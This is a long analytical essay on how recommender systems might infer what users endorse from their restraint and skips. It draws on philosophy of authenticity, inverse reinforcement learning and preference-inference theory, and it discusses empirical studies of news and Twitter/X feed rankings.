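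The gossip viewer is a typical example, since most people who write about feeds probably think better of science documentaries than of celebrity gossip. But a woman from a strict religious community might be curious about videos on evolution, skip them because she believes they would weaken her faith, and want the app to stop showing them. Like the gossip viewer, she gives up something she wants to watch for a feed she thinks is better. A secular designer may feel sure that her curiosity shows what she really wants and that the skips come from her upbringing. A designer who shares her faith may feel equally sure of the opposite. Either designer could cite Watson on upbringing or Frankfurt on endorsement, depending on which supported the answer they preferred.

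These experiments concern how people judge, and they don't show that there is no true self or that Frankfurt was wrong about it. But designers are observers too, and they build their judgments into software that millions of people use. They could guard against the problem by writing a rule for handling restraint that mentions no subject matter, then testing it on pairs of cases like these two women. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self has the person's actual preferences is at least a rule of this kind, and a designer who applies it to gossip has to apply it to evolution too. A designer who wants to treat the women differently should say openly that videos on evolution are good for people and gossip is not. That claim about what benefits users needs its own defense, because a theory of who they really are can't justify it.

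### Control and self-discovery

Brown adopts Frankfurt's distinction and adds to it. In his account, being authentic involves at least "volitional alignment", which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection, and self-understanding, because a person has to find out or work out what she endorses before she can act on it. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and regrets it. To live authentically, she would have to quit and try to become a painter, but first she has to recognize that she doesn't endorse her wish to please them.

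Restraint is a good signal by the standard of alignment. Brown complains that feeds rely on behavior that barely counts as a decision, such as looking at a flashy video for a few seconds. A person who skips a clip she wants to watch has made a decision. This is a good reason to give her skip more weight than a few seconds of viewing, if a learner could distinguish it from skips that come from boredom.

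Restraint looks less safe when judged by whether it helps people understand themselves. Brown argues that people learn what they are like partly from others. He imagines a mother who asks her son, an aspiring oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Recommendations can prompt similar questions. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix was suggesting more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and came to realize that she was bisexual. Brown considers the philosopher Casey Doyle's objection that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel stop making up their own minds. He replies that House treated the suggestions as raising a question and answered it herself, rather than deferring to Netflix.

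He therefore worries that if House had controlled her feeds so closely that they showed her only what she asked for, the suggestions might never have appeared. Restraint could have had the same effect. Suppose she had skipped the first such series, although it attracted her, because she thought of herself as someone who didn't watch that kind of thing. The suggestions would have become rarer, and their absence would have seemed to confirm her picture of herself. Her skips would have been deliberate and sincere, but based on a mistake about who she was.

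Brown replies that the risk is real but that good design can reduce it. House was helped by realizing that the system had grouped her with certain other users. A platform can let people control their feeds and still tell them about such groupings. For example, it could mention that someone often watches things popular with LGBTQ+ users and ask whether she would like more of them. She would keep control and could still be surprised.

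This would help in House's case only if the platform could put the grouping into words. Brown notes that the categories a recommender forms may match no recognizable social group, and that methods for explaining the most sophisticated systems are still missing. A question about sexuality can also be unwelcome, or dangerous if someone else is looking at the screen. The reply works better for milder subjects. An app could tell the gossip viewer that she skips celebrity clips but often reads about the same people elsewhere, and ask what she makes of that. She might discover that she likes gossip more than she had admitted, or confirm that she wants none of it. Either way, her later skips would be better evidence of what she endorses.

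### When restraint is good evidence

A skip is better evidence of endorsement if the person was tempted by the item. Someone who scrolls past a detergent advertisement gives up nothing, so the skip shows little more than boredom. To use this evidence, a learning system has to estimate how tempting each item was. But even when someone resists a strong temptation, the system still doesn't know their motive. A man may skip every video about the football club he loves, without endorsing that choice, because a jealous partner goes through his phone.

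Persistence helps separate a settled view from a mood. Suppose one user skips gossip for the first nine days of January and then watches it every night for the rest of the winter. Another skips it for eight months, gives in during a bad week, and goes back to skipping. The second pattern fits what Watson says about desires that color judgment only while they last, since the user held the same view before and after the lapse. The first user may have given in for good or changed her mind, and the log doesn't show which.

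However, people also persist in mistakes. Emily stayed in the chemistry program for a long time despite a growing wish to leave. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, considers people who are strong-willed in acting against their own best judgment. A user could be like that if she kept up a ban on gossip out of stubbornness after she no longer saw any point in it. Persistence is also hard to observe when restraint works, because once the clips have disappeared from her feed, she has nothing left to skip. The app then can't detect whether she still objects to them unless it shows her one.

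A person's behavior gives some evidence of how much she gave up by holding back and how long she kept it up. Whether she was well informed and free of social pressure is better evidence of what she endorses, because both affect why she held back, but a learner can hardly detect either from a log.

Another of Brown's imagined users, Farah, is a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. Her feed keeps showing her posts meant for conservative Muslim women because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she starts to spend less time with her relatives. Suppose that she also begins to skip the posts, including recipes and family stories she would enjoy, to stop being that sort of person. Her restraint is a sacrifice and may last for years, but it rests on a false belief about why the posts appear.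 If the app told her the real reason and she still skipped them, the skips would be much better evidence of what she wants.

False beliefs about consequences also weaken the evidence. If the Instagram user skips a cat video because they wrongly think that watching it would fill the feed with cats, the skip reflects that fear and is very weak evidence of how many cat videos they would like.

Social pressure can produce restraint that looks like conviction. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Weakness of Will* discusses a man named Joseph, who seems to judge one option better but freely takes the other. The entry suggests that he may really think the option he takes is better for him, and believe only that most people would choose differently. A user could likewise skip gossip because people she respects look down on it, even though she doesn't share their opinion. The private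 mode that Haupt and colleagues asked about would reveal some of these cases.

Privacy doesn't remove pressure that a person has absorbed. Imagine a man whose schoolmates mocked him for liking romantic films. Twenty years later, such films still tempt him, but he has skipped them consistently since he was fifteen. He knows how the app works, and nobody will ever see what he watches. Watson's test is to ask him, in a cool moment, what he has against these films. If he says that they make him discontented with his marriage and that he would rather not feel that way, the skips express a value of his. If he can say only that men don't watch them, the skips don't express a value, just as an aversion to divorce doesn't in people who no longer see a reason to stay married.

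## Three ways a learner can interpret steering

The man who skips romantic films could explain himself in a cool moment, but a recommender usually has only his skips. To get from them to an estimate of what he wants, it needs an assumption about how people with different wishes behave. Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters:

P(θ | B) ∝ P(B | θ) × P(θ)

θ (theta) stands for what a user wants, B for what she does, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(θ) is how likely each possible preference was before she did anything. P(B | θ) is how likely someone with that preference was to behave as she did. Two learners can see the same skips, start from the same P(θ) and reach opposite conclusions because they assign different values to P(B | θ).

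### Literal, teaching and strategic

**The literal rule** assumes a naive user, who responds to each item for its immediate payoff. Since people make mistakes, the usual formula allows for them but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(B | Z, θ) ∝ exp( U_θ(Z, B) )

U_θ(Z, B) is what response B to item Z is worth to a user with preference θ. If watching a clip is worth 1 more to her than skipping it, the odds that she watches are about 2.7 to 1, so a skip is moderate evidence that she doesn't enjoy the clip.

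**The teaching rule** assumes that she chooses her behavior for what it will tell a learner that uses the literal rule:

P(B | Z, θ) ∝ P_literal(θ | Z, B)

The right-hand side is the probability that a literal learner would give to her true preference after seeing B, so she favors responses that lead it to the right answer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that must find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach her destination takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. A person who is teaching always takes the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. If the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement, the literal rule gives a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed, and the teaching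 rule gives zero.

Something similar happens when a user watches a clip to the end without tapping "like". Many fans never tap it, so a learner using the literal rule infers little from the missing like. A learner using the teaching rule takes the missing like as strong evidence that she doesn't want more, because it assumes a user who wanted more would have tapped.

**The strategic rule** assumes a user who plans ahead. For each possible preference, the learner works out which plan would serve it best, and then compares those plans with what she did:

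P(B | Z, θ) = π_θ(B | Z), where π_θ maximizes E[ Σ U_θ(Zₜ, Bₜ) ]

A teacher wants the learner to get her preferences right, while a planner wants a good feed and will mislead the learner if that gets her one. The horror fan misled it by acting as if she never enjoyed comedies.

To use the strategic rule, a learner has to know what the user believes about the algorithm and how far ahead she plans. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out a version for a platform that sorts users into types. When a user opens an item, the platform multiplies the probability of each type by the rate at which that type opens such items. When she skips an item, it uses the type's skip rate instead. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The rates come from each type's planning problem, in which a user adds up the rewards from the items she opens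 as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Her best plan depends on how the platform interprets her, and the right interpretation depends on her plan. Shirali therefore looks for an equilibrium, in which plans and interpretations fit each other, and assumes that platforms have enough data to know what each type does.

### Steering as communication

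Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring a person's goals from her actions. It assumes that she pursues them efficiently, as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this assumption rules out teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is.

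"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot both act and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which only she knows. Because both get more reward when the robot learns what she wants, nobody has to tell her to teach it or program it to value learning.

The main example is about office supplies. A person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a naive person makes two staples. A robot that uses the literal rule can then infer only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes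 one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. Together with the matching calculation for paperclips, this means she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A naive person would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

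Judged by the first round alone, her choice is a small mistake, but a learner that dismissed it as noise would lose useful information. The literal rule works tolerably well in this case, because although it sets θ to exactly 0.5 when it should infer a range, the robot makes the same supplies either way. The gossip viewer's restraint has the same structure. She gives up a clip now so that the app will serve her better later, and if the app shares her objective, her sacrifice communicates her preferences to it.

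Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, in which a simulated person steered a robot across a grid and the robot then continued alone. The robot did better after routes chosen to teach it than after routes chosen to collect the most reward. It did best when it was set up to expect a somewhat imperfect person. If it was set up to expect perfect behavior, it could not distinguish between preferences that shared the same best route, and the person could not signal which one she had.

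All this depends on a shared goal, and the best results also require both players to agree beforehand on what each action means. An app that earns money from viewing time only partly shares its users' goals. The app and its users also haven't agreed on what each action means, and users skip the same clip for different reasons.

### One click in ten

Suppose an app has shown a user ten gossip clips and she has opened one. The app's model includes three kinds of user. The first dislikes gossip and opens 5 percent of such clips, mostly by accident. The second, like our gossip viewer, enjoys gossip but doesn't want it in her feed, and she gives in and opens 10 percent. The third wants a little gossip but fears that clicking will bring too much, and she opens 20 percent. These rates are invented, and the model starts by assigning the three kinds equal probability. If a user opens clips at rate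 p, the chance of exactly one click in ten is 10 × p × (1 − p)⁹.

| Kind of user | Click rate | Chance of 1 click in 10 | Probability given the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes gossip, wants none | 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.32 |
| Enjoys gossip, wants none | 0.10 | 0.387 | 0.40 |
| Wants a little, fears too much | 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.28 |

The ten clips raised the probability that she wants no gossip only from 67 to 72 percent. What the app should show her depends mostly on how bad each possible mistake is, which the log doesn't record. If withholding gossip from someone who wants a little is more than about 2.6 times as bad as showing it to someone who wants none, the app should include some.

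A learner that had settled on one rule in advance would have been more certain. Under the literal rule, the app would interpret the nine skips as lack of interest and drop gossip. Both users who want none would get the right feed, although the explanation would be wrong for one of them. If the app instead assumed that users skip gossip because they fear getting too much of it, it would bring a few clips back. That would please the user who wants a little and frustrate the one who is resisting temptation.

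More data can help. After ten clicks in a hundred clips, the three probabilities would be 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02. But the app can calculate these only if it knows the click rates. If the user who fears too much gossip is a bit more cautious and opens only 10 percent, her record will look just like that of the user who is resisting, however much data the app collects.

### Which misreading does less harm

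When an app can't tell whether someone is teaching it or merely reacting, it will sometimes apply the wrong rule. Milli and Dragan compare the two ways of getting it wrong. Let H₀ be a literal human and H₁ a teaching one. Let R₀ be a robot that uses the literal rule and R₁ one that uses the teaching rule. U(H, R) is the payoff that human and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

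The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best possible response to a teaching human, so R₀ can't do better with her. The second holds because a literal robot does at least as well with a human who adapts to it as with one who doesn't. The third holds because R₀ is the best possible response to a literal human, so R₁ can't do better with her.

It follows that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. In the grass example, a literal robot that sees a teacher take the pavement is too cautious in what it infers, since it could have concluded that the grass is not allowed. A robot that uses the teaching rule and sees a literal person take the pavement may become certain that the grass is not allowed when it is, because a literal person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed.

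The theorem holds for any task in which the human and robot share a payoff and the robot responds optimally to the kind of human it assumes. The human may be irrational, as long as her teaching works at least as well on a literal robot as her ordinary behavior does. The theorem doesn't show that the literal rule is better on average. If nearly everyone teaches, the teaching rule can still do better, because it performs best when its assumption is correct.

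Milli and Dragan then used human data from an earlier experiment with 60 Mechanical Turk participants. Each participant crossed a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants played only for their own points. The others knew that a second person would study their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colors and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

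The robot had to infer from a route which colors were safe. As the theorem predicts, it did significantly worse when it applied the teaching rule to literal players than when it applied the literal rule to teachers. More surprisingly, the literal rule also did slightly better than the teaching rule on teachers, though not significantly. The teaching model was a leading one from cognitive science, and researchers had already tuned it to these data.

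One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the teaching rule's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, and the literal rule's hardly changed. But 90 percent would still have beaten the literal rule, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the simulation didn't capture.

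A model of people that mixed literal and teaching behavior predicted the teachers' routes much better, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the colors. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted here to a feed. An app has nine observations of users whose wishes it already knows. Those who want gossip clicked twice and lingered once. Those who don't want it lingered twice and skipped four times. In an accurate model, both groups linger a third of the time, so the app can't infer anything from lingering. In an inaccurate model, people who don't want gossip linger two thirds of the time. This model predicts behavior worse, but an app that used it would take lingering as a sign that someone doesn't want gossip, which was true two of the three times someone lingered.

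The inaccurate model does better here because its error offsets a second one. The app also treats both wishes as equally common, when six of the nine observations come from people who don't want gossip. Still, an engineer who chooses the user model that best predicts clicks may get one that is worse at inferring what users want.

These results support taking a skip at face value when the app knows little else about the user. They don't support ignoring her lapses, because the literal rule also takes clicks at face value, including the forty gossip clips at one in the morning. The experiment can't show how to weigh skips against lapses, since no participant had to resist a tempting tile.

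### A learner with its own goal

Later work on feeds drops the assumption of a shared payoff. Shirali studies a platform whose only goal is to maximize how long people stay. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has two sides. The reflective side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long she stays on it.

This platform will respond to the user's restraint even if it ignores what she endorses, because it gains nothing from clips she skips. Suppose she opens every documentary and watches each for four minutes on average, but watches a gossip clip for ten minutes on average when she opens one. The platform then gains more from showing her documentaries if she opens fewer than 40 percent of the gossip clips.

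However, she has to give up clips she enjoys before her feed improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gossip clip is worth 1 to her and a documentary 2, and that the platform changes her feed only after 20 skips. Over N items, she gets N if she gives in and 2 × (N − 20) if she holds back, so restraint is better only if she plans more than 40 items ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a threshold of this kind. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the platform, while the others end up with the feed that suits the platform. Even a signal that takes little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing for her directly, can lower the threshold considerably, because it lets her object to a clip without giving it up.

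A record full of gossip doesn't show that someone would endorse a feed full of it. She may want the gossip gone as much as the gossip viewer does but plan only 30 items ahead. A learner that treats restraint as evidence of what people endorse should be careful about concluding that someone who shows no restraint endorses the gossip.

### What no amount of behavior can settle

The strategic rule might seem to solve these problems if a platform had enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that data alone will not be enough. They describe a person by two things. Her reward function R contains what she wants. Her planner p turns wants into actions, and contains all her biases and weaknesses. Her behavior π is the result of putting them together:

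π = p(R)

A learner observes a user's policy π (what she does in each situation) and has to recover her reward function R (what she wants). Her behavior is compatible with every possible R, because for any R, some planner (a way of turning wants into behavior) produces π. One such planner produces π regardless of R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

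Preferring the simplest explanation, the Occam's razor of the title, does not rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and the absurd explanations do very well by this measure. In one, the gossip viewer wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she wants exactly what she does, so she wanted to skip nine clips and open the tenth. In a third, she hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option. Each of these takes little more than a description of her behavior. A sensible explanation needs a longer program because it also has to specify how strong her impulses are and when she gives in to them. There is also an explanation of about the same length as the sensible one in which all her wants are reversed and she systematically pursues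 the opposite of what she wants.

The formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are longer. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on program length. A learner needs what they call normative assumptions about which wants are plausible or what counts as a mistake, and it can't get all of these from observation. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge each other's choices, and they often agree on who is being irrational because they share many of them.

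Kleinberg and colleagues make a normative assumption when they side with the reflective self, and so would anyone who treated the suppressed impulse as the true preference. Designers could know exactly which clips the gossip viewer would open in every mood and app setting, and still disagree about whether the skip or the click was her mistake. Many people would think it right to ask her to decide, but that is also a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

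### Changing what users expect

Behavior can answer some questions about her, such as whether she wants no gossip or fears getting too much. She would act differently in the two cases if she expected something else from the app. Ordinary logs don't show this difference, but an experiment can if it changes what people expect, as Cen and colleagues did with their music player.

An app could similarly promise a random sample of users that opening gossip clips will never bring them more than one extra clip a day, and keep that promise. The user who feared getting too much gossip now has little to fear. Suppose she opens half the clips. Users who want no gossip have no reason to change what they do.

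If the woman who opened one clip in ten opens four of the next ten after the promise, the probability that she wants a little gossip rises from 28 to about 92 percent. If she again opens only one, it falls to about 1 percent. It is then still unclear whether she dislikes gossip (39 percent) or is resisting it (60 percent), but the app should leave gossip out either way.

The private mode that Haupt and colleagues asked about would be a weaker test here, because someone who wants a feed without gossip but doesn't mind an occasional lapse might open gossip clips in it too. Both tests also depend on users trusting the app, since a user who suspects it is still keeping a record will behave as she did before.

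### Helpful at first, misleading later

A platform may also fail to notice that its users are steering. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, a theory paper by Cen and colleagues, shows that if the platform keeps the same algorithm and shares the user's goals, it never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one. This is similar to the middle step in Milli and Dragan's ranking, where a literal robot benefits from a human who adapts to it.

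The result also covers one kind of case where the platform's and the user's interests partly agree. As with the horror fan, the platform may gain from every click while the user gains or loses the same amount, depending on whether she likes the item. But the result compares a strategic user with a naive one who has the same payoffs, so it doesn't show that a platform gains when someone resists an impulse. An app that gives the gossip viewer her documentaries may well get less viewing time than if she had given in.

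The harm comes when the platform uses its data to plan a change. For example, it might wrongly expect to lose the horror fan's clicks if it demotes toxic films. Its engineers would not find this error by checking their model against current data, because the model correctly predicts clicks under the current algorithm.

A more detailed model would not necessarily help, because Cen and colleagues prove their general result even for a platform whose set of user models includes a close match for any possible behavior. A strategic user's best plan can change abruptly when the algorithm changes slightly, so data from before the change don't describe what she does after it. With naive users, a detailed enough model keeps the errors small, as long as similar estimates of a user lead to similar feeds.

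A platform could adopt the strategic rule by estimating what each user gains from each response and then calculating how she would behave under any new algorithm. Cen and colleagues think this may work in simple settings but is very hard in complex ones. Users differ, they can respond to an item in many ways, and they act on circumstances the platform can't see. For example, someone who usually shops for everyday clothes may need something for a special occasion this week.

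Adding more types of user can even leave both the user and the platform worse off. Suppose the horror fan's platform adds a fourth type, for selective viewers who click on most horror films and no comedies, and fills that type's feed half with horror and half with true crime. Her clicks fit the new type better than the old horror type, so she can no longer use them to steer the platform toward the horror feed. She never enjoys true crime, so she would enjoy only 40 percent of the new feed. If she won't click on films she dislikes just to change her type, her best option is to click openly on the comedies she likes. That gets her the half-horror, half-comedy feed, of which she enjoys 45 percent. The platform's click rate on the films it shows her falls from nearly 80 percent to 45 percent. These details are invented, but Cen and colleagues prove that cases of this kind exist.

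### When users notice the correction

People who steer notice whether it works, so they are likely to react if a platform starts to correct for it. Suppose a user would naturally open 20 percent of gossip clips, and the app matches gossip's share of her feed to the rate at which she opens it. She would prefer a 10 percent share, so she opens only half the gossip clips she would like to, and the share falls to 10 percent. The app then learns that users like her hold back by half, and it doubles the rate it observes. Gossip returns to 20 percent of her feed. She notices and opens only 5 percent. The app learns to multiply by four, and she goes down to 2.5 percent.

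Each time, she has to give up more clips to get the same feed. The data also get worse, because at 2.5 percent she opens only one clip in forty, and a single stray tap doubles the app's estimate. Another user never steers and opens 5 percent of gossip clips because that is all the gossip she cares for. If the app applies the same correction to her, gossip grows from 5 percent of her feed to 10, then 20. This second user is in much the same position as Milli and Dragan's literal human with a robot that expects a teacher.

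The contest continues because the app overrides her choice by aiming at 20 percent, the amount her impulse would produce. An app that only corrected its interpretation of her behavior would infer that she was holding back to get 10 percent, and would leave gossip there. She would then have no reason to hold back further. If the app kept gossip at that level whatever she did, she could stop skipping and enjoy the clips that came up.

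But she can benefit this way only if she knows what the app is doing. Otherwise, she will keep giving up clips for nothing. And when the app shows her an extra clip to test whether she would welcome it, she may conclude that her skips have stopped working and skip even more.

Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason to steer. They call a platform trustworthy if a user gains nothing by steering and receives a payoff of at least κ (kappa) when she simply reacts to what she sees. The second condition is necessary because a platform that shows only videos nobody likes also gives nobody a reason to steer. Their example is a YouTube user who wants "junk" in some moods and "healthy" videos in others. She is better off with two accounts if YouTube can model only one mood, but one account is enough if it recognizes both.

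An app that is trustworthy in this sense would help the user who fears too much gossip, since she could open one clip without being shown many more. It might not help the gossip viewer, because an app that measures her payoff by what she enjoys in the moment can meet both conditions and still fill her feed with gossip.

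## Whether people are better off with the feed they say they want

Suppose an app takes the gossip viewer's skips at face value and gives her documentaries. Her viewing time falls from 40 minutes a day to 25. She may be better off, because she gets part of her evening back, or worse off, because the app has become dull, and the drop in viewing time doesn't show which.

Measuring engagement can't settle whether the user's impulse or her restraint should count, because the dispute is about what her engagement is worth. Watching fifteen minutes less is a loss to her if the impulse should count and a benefit if the restraint should. A company that judges the change by viewing time has already assumed that the impulse should count. The same problem arises with AI assistants. Shirali gives the example of a chatbot that charges for each call. A long conversation may help a student, while a short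 one suits an engineer who wants a quick answer.

### Watching more and gaining less

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the problem would arise even at a company that cared only about its users' benefit. In their model of an impulsive and a reflective self, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, but can leave only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive one. The model needs four quantities:

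- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as she still wants to watch.
- W is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after foods like potato chips.

A session has two parts. While the reflective self wants to watch, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings her v̄ − W. After that she gains nothing from further items and loses W on each, but she keeps watching as long as they pull her along. The average number of these extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Her expected number of items T and her expected net benefit S are therefore

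T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. The company can observe T but not S.

In an invented example, W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8, so she wants to watch five items on average. The company then makes its items more tempting but no better.

| Chance that an item pulls her on (p) | Items watched (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|
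| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would run to 14 items and leave her 4 worse off than if she had done something else, so she stays away. The company sees viewing rise with every change until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, that value is 5/6, and she watches ten items.

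Suppose the company had instead found better documentaries, which raised q to 0.875 and left p at zero. She would again watch eight items, but her benefit would be 8 instead of the 2 she gets when p is 0.75. The company cannot tell from the length of her sessions which of the two changes it has made.

In the model, a pull isn't always harmful. A lively documentary may be both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. If v̄ rises with p, so that v̄ = 2 + p, her benefit climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to 5 at p = 0.8 and 0.5 at p = 0.9.

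However, benefit falls in the table only because the model gives the extra items no value. Suppose she enjoys each of them and we value that enjoyment at 1.5. Each extra item then adds 0.5 after subtracting W, and raising p to 0.75 increases her benefit from 5 to 6.5. So the model explains how viewing time can rise while endorsed benefit falls, but it doesn't establish that endorsed benefit is the right thing to measure.

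Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to estimate what it can't observe. It could survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. It could ask people how long they want to spend and compare this with how long they do spend. The gap in the model is p/(1 − p), or three items when p is 0.75. A company shouldn't simply minimize this gap, since someone who never opens the app has no gap either. It could also check whether longer sessions come from fewer and fewer people. Or it could introduce autoplay. If viewing of celebrity gossip then grows much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the stronger pull. All these methods depend on assumptions the company has to make about how the two selves respond.

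### What people would ideally read

A more direct approach is to give some people what tempts them and others what they would ideally want, and then ask how it went. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. The ideal rating comes close to an endorsed preference. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten articles from people's interest in the other 42.

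In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of those 42 articles now and how likely they were to save it for later. The researchers didn't ask about their ideals, so the models had to infer them. The models could do this only because the first group had said which of their wants were ideals, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe still applies. Each participant then received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten articles, which was either the one they would most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the ideal model tended to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model tended to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

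Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, they all had to read the recommended article, so that the ratings would not come only from people who chose it. The answers are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the first row and the price.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
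| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All these differences are statistically significant. People given the ideal recommendation enjoyed the article less but felt better about the time they spent on it. This was equally true of those who would have chosen the article and those who would not.

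The effects are modest, though. Even with ideal recommendations, readers' average rating of whether the article had made them better off was just below the middle of the scale. The conflict between the two kinds of preference was also fairly mild. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the first group, using a 100-point scale, the ideal recommendation scored about 15 points higher than the actual one on ideal preference and only about 4 points lower on actual preference. These readers gave up little of what tempted them for a large gain in what they ideally wanted, but the gossip viewer may have to give up much more.

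Reading one article also differs from using a feed. Someone might be glad to have read one piece on personal finance but sick of the subject after a month. And a person who has just read the piece may say her time was well spent because she thinks a sensible person would say so. The higher price people were willing to pay counts only somewhat against this worry, since nobody had to pay it.

### Tweets people asked for

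Khambatta and colleagues chose the articles themselves, whereas Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used people's own Twitter feeds in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. For each tweet, users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

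Overall, users preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. So time spent and stated wishes roughly agree for tweets as a whole but conflict for political tweets. This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which engagement is a good guide to benefit for some content but not for other content.

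The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the political tweets it selected than after reading those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a user had judged as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than those from the engagement ranking, but they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They contained less abuse of the user's own side than the engagement feeds, and about as much abuse of the opposing side.

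A user may sincerely endorse such a feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side is partly a considered preference. If so, a feed can serve a user's endorsed preferences and still be bad for the people she argues with, and it may hide views from her that she would have been better off hearing. Milli and colleagues also found that breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones made the feeds far less hostile without adding tweets from the user's own side.

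The simulated feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a week.

A more recent study suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in the posts in their feeds in autumn 2024. The accounts they followed mostly posted things that fit the users' values (an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match). The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against the users' values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

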